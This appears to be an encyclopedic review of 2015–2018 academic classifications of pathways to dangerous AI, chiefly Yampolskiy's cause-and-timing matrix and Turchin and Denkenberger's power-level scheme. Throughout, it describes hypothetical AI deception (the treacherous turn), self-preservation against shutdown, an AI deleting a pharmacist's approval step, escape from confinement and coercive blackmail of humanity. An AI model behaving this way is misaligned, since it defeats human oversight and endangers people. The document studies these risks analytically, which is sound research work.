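# Academic classifications of pathways to dangerous AI in the mid-2010s

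## What had been written about dangerous AI before 2015

Between 2015 and 2018, a small number of researchers tried to list and sort the ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system could become dangerous to people. A pathway, in their sense, is how a system becomes dangerous, such as through a programming error, sabotage or a change the system makes to its own code. The harm that follows, such as a blackout or a war, is not part of the pathway. These researchers were mostly thinking of future systems that would be as capable as people or far more capable. Much of what they sorted came from earlier writing, a good part of it from outside universities.

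### The singularitarian community

The core of that earlier writing is an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge built on this in a 1993 essay that popularised the word "singularity" for such a moment. Burden (2023) recounts in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that Vinge already mentioned human extinction as a possible result. The astronomer Martin Rees compared belief in a coming singularity to the Christian belief in the Rapture. Burden finds that scepticism reasonable for its time, since nobody had yet offered a formal framework or any observations to support the idea.

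Some people who took the idea seriously organised around it and called themselves singularitarians. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, initially to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The institute's emphasis later moved to averting the harm such a system might do. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It eventually became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its supporters argued on a mailing list called SL4 and, from 2009, on Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong. The writers around the institute, the list and the forum made up the singularitarian community. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute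 at Oxford in 2005, worked on the same questions from inside a university.

Most of the community's case appears in two works. Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) was published in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) reported finding no major works on the subject to cite. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the ideas of the preceding decade and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

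### The standard story

Broadly, these works describe a scenario in which researchers build a "seed AI", a program of modest ability that is good at improving itself. It improves itself until it is far more capable than any human, then takes control of the world and pursues goals that leave no room for people. Unlike the robots in films, it is not malicious.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI repeatedly improves its own design, and each version is better than the last at making the next. For example, an AI that is good at programming might find a faster way to train AI systems and use it to train a successor, which then finds an even faster way that the first one missed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a recent analysis from Forethought, cites a 2001 text by Yudkowsky for the term.

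Takeoff is the period in which an AI rises from about human level to far above it. Usage varies, but a "hard" takeoff generally lasts days to months and a "soft" one years. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages, also counts takeoffs lasting decades as soft. An AI that matched a good engineer in March and outclassed every research institute on Earth by May would have had a hard takeoff. Bostrom instead distinguished a fast takeoff of minutes to days, a moderate one of months or years, and a slow one of decades or centuries.

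Bostrom also proposed a simple model of the speed, which *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong reading-group post of October 2014, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Early on, the effort comes from human engineers. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the AI itself. If the effort is then proportional to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and the AI improves only at a steady rate. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on recalcitrance, which Bostrom gave reasons to expect to be low. A project could buy more hardware, and an AI that could read at machine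 speed could learn from the whole internet. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

The reading-group post argues that feedback of this kind is common but usually weak. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time and its next improvement arrives faster by a factor of 1.0005. An explosion needs a project that supplies most of its own inputs, and the post describes reaching that point as hard to imagine. A comment below the post adds that the builders of a human-level AI would probably have already used up the cheap hardware and free text. The economist Robin Hanson had raised doubts about rapid self-improvement before *Superintelligence* was published, in an online debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, and his review of the book again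 questioned whether a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. The objection matters for any classification of dangers because several of those in the literature, but not all, need a hard takeoff.

If one AI pulls ahead that fast, its rivals have no time to catch up, and it may become a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making power at the top of the world. A world government without rivals would be one example. In the standard story, the singleton is an AI, and the community's writers tried to imagine how it could take control from inside a computer. In one of their illustrations, the AI works out how proteins fold, has a laboratory make some to order, and about a week later has molecular machinery that can build whatever it designs.

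According to the community, such an AI would do harm because it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers or humanity want. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a shutdown would not remove the danger, because the AI can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. It therefore has a reason to keep counting and to turn the planet into counting equipment.

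Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the main argument of Bostrom's book step by step, including two premises that explain why the paperclip case is meant seriously. One is that a superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth under its control, including people. The other, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a more intelligent system will not necessarily have kinder ones. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro supplied a further step, that an AI is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, if it stays in operation, keeps the goal unchanged and acquires resources. People who might switch it off are then an obstacle, even to an AI that makes paperclips. These arguments assume the AI is an agent that works out which action best serves its goal and then takes it. Burden points out that humans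 are generally intelligent and do not obviously behave that way, so it remains open whether advanced AI systems would.

Bostrom argued that a misaligned AI could pass its tests and later make a "treacherous turn", behaving well while weak and then turning against its makers. For example, an AI's goal might be to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being helpful, so every test goes well. Once it is capable enough, it can achieve the same goal more reliably by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. If it can foresee that the sponsor would object, it has reason to hide the plan until the sponsor can no longer stop it. Good behaviour in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it becomes weaker as the AI becomes more capable.

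The standard story describes essentially one pathway, in which well-meaning people build the wrong thing by mistake, and it hardly covers sabotage, crime or war. This focus was deliberate. Yudkowsky reasoned that few people would knowingly destroy the world, so the case to worry about was people doing so because they misunderstood what their actions would do. In his version, researchers accumulate algorithms that work without understanding how the whole system works, and believe without good reason that the result will be friendly.

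### The academic turn

From about 2014 the subject began to move into journals and conferences. An early example was a long survey by Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The survey began within the community. MIRI first issued it as a report, and "a great many" LessWrong readers commented on drafts, according to *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, the post that opened the forum's discussion of it. The physics journal *Physica Scripta* published the survey online in December 2014. It was written too early to take Bostrom's book into account, so it is a fair picture of the literature just before the book.

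Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks, including new ones. They called a risk catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. They gave two arguments that AGI posed such a risk. One was the standard argument, in which the danger arises suddenly. In the other, it builds gradually as companies and armies automate one job after another because machines are cheaper. They leave more and more decisions to autonomous systems, until people can no longer replace those systems even if they stop obeying. Sotala and Yampolskiy could point to small existing cases of machines acting too fast for their supervisors, such as the part that automated trading played in the stock market "flash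 crash" of 2010. In both arguments, an AI could do the damage simply by being indifferent to people, who, in a remark they quoted from Yudkowsky, are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Most of the survey sorts remedies into three groups: measures for society to take, such as regulation; external constraints on an AGI, such as confining it; and designs meant to make an AGI safe from within. For the medium term, the authors favoured regulation and confinement, among other things, and for the long term they put more hope in systems that learn human values. The survey did not attempt a comparable classification of the ways in which an AI might become dangerous.

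Research funding followed this attention. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on the danger. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded research grants, including one to a project called "Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence". The work it funded included Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). The paper went to a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies. Yampolskiy described it as, to the best of his knowledge, the first systematic classification of pathways, though he cited earlier lists of AI failures, including one that Alexey Turchin had posted in 2015. He also thanked Seth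 Baum for comments on a draft. Turchin and Baum each later co-authored their own classification. The three schemes are therefore not independent, and where they agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What a classification should do

A good classification serves some purpose, covers every case, and has categories that do not overlap. A video shop with separate shelves for comedies, French films and films of the 1960s fails the last requirement. A French comedy of 1965 belongs on all three shelves, so two assistants will put it in different places, and anyone who adds up the shelves will count it three times. Overlapping categories cause the same double counting in risk estimates. The probability that at least one of two things happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen, so leaving out the subtraction overstates the danger.

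Gaps in coverage are harder to notice. If a school survey on how pupils arrive lists only walking, bus and car, a child who cycles has no box to tick, and the school may never find out that it needs a bicycle rack. Adding a box marked "other" would give the child a box to tick, but the school still wouldn't know that the child cycles.

A scheme can pass both of these tests and still be useless. Shelving library books by the main colour of their spines gives every book exactly one place, but does not help a reader find books on beekeeping. Whether a scheme is useful depends on who is using it. An engineer checking a system before release needs to know where faults get in, while a government with a limited budget needs to know which faults are likely and how much damage they would do. Some overlap between categories can also be acceptable. Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems he lists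 would fit several of his categories, and files each under the one where he thinks it is most likely to occur. This overlap is a minor problem for a checklist but a serious one for statistics.

Yampolskiy's scheme sorts pathways by what made the system dangerous and by whether this happened before or after people put it into use. In a 2018 article that grew out of Turchin's list, Turchin and David Denkenberger sorted them by how powerful the AI is at the time and by which agent is at fault. Anthony Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would produce one unwanted outcome, in this case a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence.

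## Yampolskiy's classification by cause and timing

Yampolskiy's paper appeared online in November 2015 and takes up six pages in the proceedings of the workshop, which met in Phoenix the following February. He addresses one question, "How did AI become hazardous?", and says much less about what a hazardous system would do.

Yampolskiy took the meaning of "hazardous" from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of ways information can do harm. Bostrom defined an AI hazard as a computer-related risk that comes mainly from a program's "cognitive sophistication" rather than from the equipment it initially controls. A superintelligence that could only exchange text with its keepers would be an AI hazard, since it might talk or hack its way out. Bostrom distinguished this from a robot hazard, which comes from a machine's physical capabilities, as with a driverless vehicle that carries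 missiles and can launch them on its own initiative. Yampolskiy quoted only the definition of an AI hazard.

### The matrix

Yampolskiy sorts dangerous systems in a table with two rows for timing and four columns for cause. He puts only letters in the cells, and the examples added here come from his text.

| | External cause: on purpose | External cause: by mistake | External cause: environment | Internal cause: independently |
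|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-deployment** | a. A programmer sabotages the software | c. Designers give the system the wrong goal | e. Researchers run code from an alien signal | g. A self-improving "seed" drifts from its rules |
| **Post-deployment** | b. A hacker reverses the objective | d. The system mishears a command | f. A cosmic ray flips a bit | h. An AI strips out its own safeguards |

The row shows whether a system acquires its undesirable properties before or after people put it into use. Yampolskiy does not define deployment more precisely than that. External causes are sources of danger outside the system, which he divides into deliberate actions, side effects of poor design, and miscellaneous cases involving the system's surroundings. An internal cause is a change the system makes to itself.

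Neither axis measures how likely a pathway is or how much damage it would do. Otjacques (2019) makes this point in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, a thesis he defended at Louvain in 2017, which goes through all eight cells with machine learning in mind.

### The eight cells

Cell a holds systems that somebody builds or alters to do harm. The first examples are military systems, including robot soldiers, drones, and cyberweapons that break into networks and disrupt infrastructure. When Yampolskiy wrote, a person still approved each decision to kill, but he saw no technical obstacle to removing that person. The cell also covers sabotage. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor with access could change the software before release, hackers could get at unfinished code, and someone could deliberately train the system on unsafe data. Criminals might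 build an AI to trade on inside information or run an illegal market, hoping that they would not be held legally responsible. An armed drone is largely a robot hazard by Bostrom's definitions, so cell a includes systems that Yampolskiy's opening definition leaves out.

In cell b, someone puts a safe system to harmful use after its release. The simplest way is to lie to it or order it to do something illegal. Yampolskiy expected this to become easier once companies sold ready-made AI to which the buyer only had to add goals. A hacker could also make a system harmful with a very small change. For example, a medical research AI might try to maximise a score that falls with every new case of cancer. If someone changed a minus sign to a plus, each new case would raise the score, and the AI would try to cause cancer. An AI that cares about its own survival, or about some person, might give in to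 blackmail, and a "cognitive virus" might influence it as a cult influences its members. Activists who believe that all intelligent beings should be free might release an unsafe AI from the laboratory holding it. Otjacques adds a real attack in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and an image-recognition system mistook it for a speed-limit sign under every condition they tested.

Design mistakes, which Yampolskiy places in cell c, were probably the most discussed danger at the time. They include ordinary bugs, an objective that gives some factor far too much weight, and goals that conflict with human values. They also include failing to make a system accept correction, since it may then resist when its makers try to repair it or switch it off. Yampolskiy adds copying an unvetted person's brain into a computer, which could give that person's greed and envy much more power. He also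 includes an AI that the Islamic State builds correctly to enforce Sharia law and one that the West builds correctly to enforce liberal democracy, each of which would look malevolent to the other side.

Cell d covers mistakes after deployment. A system might mishear a spoken command because different phrases sound alike, taking "recognize speech using common sense" for "wreck a nice beach you sing calm incense". A system that read its user's thoughts to save typing might carry out a nightmare. Users might also give an order they had not thought through. The rest of the cell lists many systems that do their jobs badly or too well, such as artificial lawyers that find dangerous loopholes, artificial accountants that bring down the economy, and an AI meant to protect humanity that becomes an over-strict parent. Even a "tool AI", which only answers questions in one field, might seize extra computers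 to answer them better.

The two environment cells are the most speculative. In cell e, people obtain a complete AI from an unknown source. Astronomers might extract one from an alien radio signal, or an automated search through possible programs might find one. Yampolskiy also lists copies of animal minds, and whatever might result if someone found a way to run inactive stretches of DNA as computer code. Otjacques knew of no real examples of these. Cell f has a firmer physical basis. Manufacturing defects and cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit, a single 0 or 1 in a computer's data. If one bit recorded whether an AI was friendly, flipping it would make the AI unfriendly. Yampolskiy grants that this is very unlikely, but includes it because the probability is not zero.

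Cell g covers recursive self-improvement, which Yampolskiy considered one of the most likely routes to superintelligence. As a seed AI rewrites itself, it might become self-aware, emotional or independent, and so less likely to obey the rules its makers built in. It would probably also need more and more resources, and acquiring them could harm life on Earth. This resembles the robot rebellion of films, which he thought the least likely pathway to dangerous AI. The two judgements are compatible because sabotage or a design error could make a much weaker system dangerous long before a superintelligence exists.

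Cell h covers what a self-improving AI might do once it is very capable. It might compare its beliefs with the world, conclude that its built-in friendliness is a bias with no basis in logic or physics, and remove it. It might become addicted to stimulating its own reward signal. An AI that developed emotions might act on them, for example by stealing from the rich to give to the poor. Yampolskiy also lists conflicts between an AI's internal parts, individually safe AIs that become dangerous as a group, and Bostrom's treacherous turn.

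### Why the cause matters

If a system's owners know how it went wrong, they know whom to guard against and when. Computer security researchers had used this idea for decades. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, documented 50 real flaws and recorded, among other things, whether someone had introduced each one intentionally. They reasoned that if most flaws are accidents, an organisation should spend more on reviewing and testing its code. If most of the serious flaws are malicious, reviews and tests will help much less, and the money is better spent on hiring trustworthy programmers, staging mock attacks and detecting viruses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. It lists measures such as checking customers' identities and strengthening cybersecurity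 for intentional harm, and better accountability and the analysis of past failures for unintentional harm.

The reversed sign in the cancer example shows why the defect alone does not identify its cause. A hacker could reverse the sign (cell b), a tired programmer could mistype it (cell c), or a stray particle could flip it (cell f, for which Otjacques gives an inverted sign as an example). The faulty line of code and the harm would be the same each time. Better passwords would stop only the hacker, a second programmer reading the code would probably catch only the typing error, and error-correcting memory would protect only against the particle.

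Before release, the people who can sabotage a system are mostly those who work on it or have broken into the project. After release, they include anyone who can reach it, possibly through the internet. A developer who finds a fault before release can hold the product back, but one who finds it afterwards has to track down every copy and persuade users to install a correction.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital uses an AI to set doses of a blood-thinning drug, and several patients bleed dangerously. The bleeding could have at least four different causes, and the first report would probably look much the same for each.

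In the first, a rival company bribes an employee of the developer, who adds false records to the training data. The records indicate that elderly patients tolerate high doses, and the system learns this. It passes its tests because the testers drew their cases from the same records. This example belongs in cell a. The developer should have limited who could change the data and tested the system on records from elsewhere.

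In the second case, which belongs in cell c, nobody intends harm. The developers reward the system for preventing blood clots but forget to penalise it for causing bleeding, so it learns that more of the drug is always better. Background checks on the staff would not have helped, but a doctor who reviewed the objective would have had a good chance of spotting the omission.

In the third story, the system is sound and correctly installed, but a cosmic ray flips the first bit of a patient's stored dose. This changes the dose from 5 milligrams (0101 in binary) to 13 (1101), and the patient receives the larger amount. This case belongs in cell f. To guard against it, the hospital needs error-correcting memory, or at least a separate device that blocks any dose above a fixed limit.

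In the fourth, the system keeps revising its own program while in use. It finds that waiting for a pharmacist's approval delays treatment and lowers its score, so it deletes that step. This failure belongs in cell h. The developer should have put the approval step where the system could not edit it, and the hospital should have tested every revision as a new product.

A hospital that bought protection against only one of these would remain exposed to the other three. The grid does not help investigators identify the cause, since they must know it before they can choose a cell. They can still use the grid as a checklist to avoid stopping at the first plausible answer.

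The grid also shows where little work is being done. Yampolskiy observed that most AI safety research dealt with poor design, which is one of the grid's four columns. He considered the neglect of deliberate malice the most serious gap. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) counted hundreds of papers with proposals for a safe machine, but they knew of only one on how someone might build a malevolent machine, which was the follow-up to the taxonomy. They found this imbalance odd because computer security researchers publish about as much on attacks as on defences.

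However, a neglected cell may not need more attention. Hardly anyone studies hostile code from alien signals, for example, but no one has ever received such code. The grid gives cell e the same space as cell a, so readers need outside evidence to decide which gap matters. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) avoids this problem by keeping only the four cells for purpose and mistake when it classifies present-day systems. The full matrix is easy to remember, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), from a group at MIT, gives its simplicity as one reason for using it as a starting point.

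### Three distinctions on two axes

The scheme depends on three separate questions: whether someone intended the danger, whether it came from outside or inside the system, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Two answers to each question give eight combinations. Yampolskiy's matrix also has eight cells, but they don't match these combinations because he puts the first two questions on a single axis. He asks about intention only when the cause is external, and he adds a third kind of external cause, the environment, for which the question hardly arises. *RiskNet* (2026), a later collection of AI incidents from the news, separates the questions again, recording for each incident whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the cause was intentional, and when it arose.

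Because of this compression, the "independently" column mixes very different dangers. Cell h includes both an AI that pretends for years to be harmless and IBM's Watson, which had picked up swearing from bad data. Developers can clean up a swearing AI's data and check that the swearing has stopped, but a check like that is no use against an AI that is only pretending to be harmless.

Neither example fits the column's definition of an internal cause, either, which is a change that the system makes to itself. Watson's swearing came from data that people had given it. An AI that makes a treacherous turn need not alter itself, since its goal may have been bad from the beginning. If its designers gave it that goal by accident, the cause belongs in cell c.

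The two columns for human causes have a similar difficulty. Cell c is for mistakes, yet it includes the Islamic State's AI, which does exactly what its builders want. Landwehr and colleagues had met this problem in ordinary software and allowed for flaws that are intentional but not malicious, such as a feature that lets engineers repair a program remotely but also lets intruders in. The border of the environment column is unclear too. Copying an unvetted human brain is a mistake in cell c, while copying an animal's brain falls under the environment in cell e. Otjacques offers a possible reason, which is that nothing in cell e derives from a human mind. But somebody still has to decide to run the copy, and if that is a mistake with a human brain, it seems to be one with a chimpanzee's too.

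Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, partly fixed this by making human intention a separate dimension with four levels: accidental, negligent, intentional and malicious. They call a failure negligent if people could have foreseen it but did not. They coded three other dimensions separately: the consequences, how easily people could have prevented the failure, and the stage of the product's life at which it entered. The resulting schema is more complex than the original. Four levels of intention, four of preventability and six stages make 96 combinations, even without the consequences. Scott and Yampolskiy also dropped the internal column of the 2015 matrix. They coded the human agency in the *Terminator* films, in which a machine becomes self-aware and attacks humanity, as negligent and intentional, whereas the 2015 matrix would put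 the same story under "independently".

Some dangers have no obvious place in the matrix. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, call the matrix useful but incomplete because it assumes that the creators of an AI system share one intention, which the system either serves or fails to serve. In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs from many companies reacted to one another, and the US stock market lost more than a trillion dollars in value within minutes. No company had designed the combination, so it had no designer's purpose to depart from. Yampolskiy recognized that safe AIs can be dangerous in groups, but he placed this danger in cell h, among self-modifications, even though none of the programs in such a group has to modify itself.

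Yampolskiy's grid also has no category for competition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the sources of danger into intentional, accidental, internal and "environmental/structural", which closely resemble Yampolskiy's four columns. Its environmental source, however, is the pressure on companies and armies to release unsafe systems before their rivals do. That pressure affects far more systems than cosmic rays do, but someone using Yampolskiy's grid would have to record the result as a designer's mistake, or perhaps as a deliberate act.

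### Before and after

The timing axis also has a flaw. Yampolskiy defines its rows as the stages at which a system acquires its undesirable properties, but cell d opens with undetected bugs, design mistakes and misaligned goals that a system "may still contain" after deployment. The system acquired these earlier, so by his definition they belong in cell c. After deployment, people notice them or suffer from them. Only some of cell d's examples, such as the misheard order and the badly chosen one, clearly begin once the system is in use.

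Landwehr and colleagues avoided this confusion by asking when a flaw entered the system. They mostly studied flaws discovered after release, so sorting by date of discovery would have put nearly all of them in one class. Sorting by entry was more informative, with 38 of their 50 flaws entering during development, 3 during maintenance and 9 during operation. Their sample was not random, so the proportions may not hold for software in general, but they show how much the choice of question affects the result.

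Suppose the hospital's dosing system calculates doses from body weight in kilograms, but nothing on the screen says so. A nurse enters a weight in pounds, and the patient receives 2.2 times the proper dose. The nurse's mistake came after deployment, which suggests cell d, but the designers' mistake came before it, which suggests cell c. Otjacques puts poorly designed screens in cell d. Yet the simplest fix is to print "kg" next to the box before release. A hospital guided by cell d might train its nurses instead.

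Real failures often span both rows. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses in a series of accidents in the 1980s. Scott and Yampolskiy assign that failure to the design, development and operation stages. They assign the unsafe cancer treatments that IBM's Watson recommended to both testing and operation. Yampolskiy had conceded in the original paper that problems can enter at both stages, but a system in his matrix still gets one letter. He places a problem that fits several cells in the most likely one but does not give his estimates of likelihood, so others can reproduce his choices only if they share those estimates. He did not follow this rule strictly himself, since AIs that grab resources appear in both cell d and cell g.

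The word "deployment" is also ambiguous. A developer may release a general-purpose AI to a software company, which adapts it and sells it to a hospital. The hospital may then try it on one ward before using it on all of them. Any of these steps could count as deployment. *Astra* (2026) uses three stages instead of two, separating the risks of putting a system into service from those of everyday use. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker divided mistakes another way, into those made in the learning phase and those made in the performance phase. In their best-known example of a learning-phase mistake, a vision system meant to recognise tanks learned to recognise the backgrounds of the photographs instead. This division matches the original rows only if a system stops learning when it goes into use, and the systems in the "independently" column never stop learning.

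Yampolskiy acknowledges the problem in his discussion of cell h. For an AI that keeps improving itself, he writes, the difference between pre- and post-deployment is "very blurry", and it might make more sense to ask whether the AI has passed the human level. He uses that test for the rest of the cell. The bottom row therefore means "after release" in three columns and "after becoming superhuman" in the fourth, and these meanings can conflict. Suppose a seed AI passes the human level in a laboratory and then turns dangerous before anyone has put it to use. It belongs in cell g by the row label but in cell h by the new test. The reverse is true of a modest self-improving assistant that goes wrong after release while still well below human level.

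## Turchin and Denkenberger's classification by level of AI power

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, published online in *AI & Society* in May 2018, uses the AI's level of power as one of its two axes. Yampolskiy used the human level of ability as a dividing line in only one of his eight cells. Turchin belonged to the Science for Life Extension Foundation, and Denkenberger's affiliations included the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on food supply after global disasters.

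Turchin and Denkenberger thought that public debate focused on a mild danger, in which AI takes people's jobs, and an extreme one, in which a superintelligence turns everyone into paperclips. They argued that many other catastrophes are possible and that a different kind dominates at each level of AI power. If they are right, no single remedy can be enough. For example, teaching a superintelligence human values would not stop a computer virus.

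Turchin and Denkenberger count only catastrophes that end in human extinction or the end of civilisation. They would exclude a disaster that killed 50 million people but left most countries functioning. Sotala and Yampolskiy would call that disaster catastrophic, because their threshold is ten million deaths. Turchin and Denkenberger also set aside unemployment, accidents with self-driving cars and futures full of extreme suffering, although their table has a cell for "AI-driven unemployment".

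### The ladder of power

The lowest category is narrow AI, which does particular tasks and does not improve itself. Its first level is the AI of 2018, which could play games and drive cars. Its second level is "robotic brains" with some command of language, which might run military drones and household robots. Turchin and Denkenberger thought such systems could appear as early as 2024.

Young AI is the next level. It is more capable than most people but not yet superintelligent, and it is already improving itself and has to fight for its survival. It begins as a seed AI, probably with help from its makers. After its treacherous turn, it becomes a "jailed" AI, which has rebelled but is still under its makers' control. Once it escapes into the internet, it is a "hidden" AI, still too weak to take over the world. An AI might skip some of these stages.

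In Turchin and Denkenberger's classification, a mature AI is one that has already taken over. It first rules the Earth as a singleton and later spreads through space as a "galactic" AI.

The levels do not all measure the same thing. A jailed AI that copies itself onto an outside server becomes a hidden AI without becoming more intelligent. It does gain power, because it can now rent computers and hire people, so the order is defensible. But the treacherous turn is an event, jail is a situation, and superintelligence is a degree of ability, and they may not occur in the order of the classification.

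### Whose agency is at fault

The other axis has ten columns in five groups, according to whose action or failure brings the catastrophe about.

Three columns cover harm caused by people. The error column covers mistakes by programmers or operators, and the terror column covers deliberate harm by hackers, hostile states or doomsday cults. These two categories come from the philosopher Émile P. Torres. Turchin and Denkenberger added a third for people who "rationally" take risks, such as the owners of an AI company who put profit before safety. They put the word in quotation marks because each risk-taker ignores all the others. If 100 companies each accept an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

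One column covers the AI's own errors and bugs. Three more cover bad relationships between an AI and people, in which the AI does not share human values, misinterprets them, or faithfully serves malevolent people. Another covers several agents that interact badly, as in an arms race, where each side acts sensibly but all of them end up worse off. The remedy in that case has to bind every side, because restraining only one would not help.

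The last two columns involve no agent. In one, an AI that only answers questions or serves as a tool does harm without aims of its own. In the other, the AI needed to prevent a separate disaster does not exist or does not act. Turchin and Denkenberger also counted a long delay in building superintelligence as a danger, because they believed it was humanity's best chance of controlling advanced biotechnology.

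The table below merges the original table's ten columns into their five groups. Each entry is one of the authors' examples, and the number in brackets shows how many filled cells in the original table that entry represents.

| Level of AI | People | The AI's own errors | AI and people at odds | Several agents | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow:** current | Accident in critical infrastructure (3) | | | | AI helps to develop other weapons of mass destruction (2) |
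| **Narrow:** robotic brains | Swarms of killer drones (3) | Ransomware that improves itself (1) | | An economy that grows without people (1) | Super-addictive drug (2) |
| **Young:** human-level | | | | Robots replace people (1) | Simulations without feelings replace people (1) |
| **Young:** treacherous turn | | | AI kills people to dominate the world (2) | | |
| **Young:** jailed | | | AI causes a disaster in order to escape (1) | | |
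| **Young:** hidden | | | AI uses people's atoms as material (1) | | |
| **Mature:** singleton | | AI halts (1) | Paperclip maximiser (3) | Cold war between two AIs (1) | "Ignorant AI" (1) |
| **Mature:** galactic | | Philosophical problems (1) | | Attack by an alien AI (1) | |

The original table has 80 cells, of which 26 are filled: 12 for narrow AI, 6 for young AI and 8 for mature AI. The pattern fits the thesis, since all six cells in which people alone are at fault belong to narrow AI, and clashes between an AI and people begin only with the treacherous turn.

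Turchin and Denkenberger chose the examples and left the relative probability of each danger to future work, so the table cannot establish that any kind of catastrophe "dominates" a level. An empty cell also does not mean that nothing could happen there. Yampolskiy describes activists who free an AI from its laboratory, which would belong in the cell for human terror and jailed AI, but that cell is empty. The column for the AI's own errors is empty for every kind of young AI, though Turchin and Denkenberger discuss AIs that break down while rewriting themselves.

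### Narrow AI and the loss of infrastructure

At the lowest level, Turchin and Denkenberger worried most about computer viruses equipped with some AI. Such a virus would not understand the world as a person does, but it could be superhuman at finding holes in software or writing deceptive emails. It might read someone's correspondence and send a colleague a message in that person's usual style, with an attachment described as the new version of an article. It could also adapt itself to many types of hardware. The damage would depend on how many machines it reached and how much harm each could do. A virus would have to reach a huge number of household robots to do as much damage as it could by reaching a few nuclear weapons control systems.

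Turchin and Denkenberger described how a computer virus could end civilisation by disabling infrastructure. They expected that power stations, transport and food production, which once ran without computers, would lose the ability to do so. A virus that shut the computers down would then leave people without food, heating or medicine, and nuclear plants and dams would become dangerous for lack of maintenance.

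Turchin and Denkenberger concede that a virus confined to one domain would probably not cause extinction. Their worst case requires either many viruses at once or a single virus that is designed for maximum damage and reaches almost every computer. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare and owners could disconnect the most vulnerable machines. The mechanism explains a very large disaster well, but it doesn't explain as well why the survivors could not rebuild.

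In another scenario, ransomware holds the money it extorts as cryptocurrency and spends it on its own growth. It pays people to infect more computers and programmers to add features. The table calls this self-improving, although the programmers make the improvements. A program like this could keep getting better without the intelligence to redesign itself, as long as it could pay for the work.

Other dangers at this level develop slowly. AI-made entertainment, perhaps combined with drugs or brain stimulation, might become so absorbing that people stopped having children. An automated economy might keep producing and trading while needing people less and less, until after a century or so they were like an endangered species that had lost its habitat. No one makes a single fatal decision in these scenarios, so they appear in the columns for several agents or none.

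### A young AI in a hurry

A young AI is dangerous because, unlike a superintelligence, it has limited abilities and little time. Its owners may switch it off, and a rival may overtake it. It would therefore choose crude methods. A superintelligence with molecular machines might take over the world without killing anyone, while a young AI might have no better option than to provoke a nuclear war or use a fairly simple biological weapon or a computer virus.

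The AI's final goal would make little difference at this stage, because it would first need to survive and gain power whether it aimed to make paperclips, create smiles or sincerely help people. An AI that aimed to help might choose a gentler method, but only if that did not endanger its success. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a benevolent AI that builds a doomsday weapon and threatens to use it unless people submit. If the AI valued victory highly enough, it might accept a 99% chance of having to carry out the threat. Their table lists this blackmail under AI that serves malevolent people, which doesn't fit an AI acting on its own.

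A jailed AI can act only through the channel its keepers allow, such as short written advice. The novelist Stanisław Lem described how such advice could kill. In his example, people ask a machine to stop population growth. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each is harmless alone, but together they activate a dangerous combination of two genes. The machine has no malice and is only solving the problem it was given. An AI that wanted to escape might help start a war, hoping its operators would release it to fight on their side.

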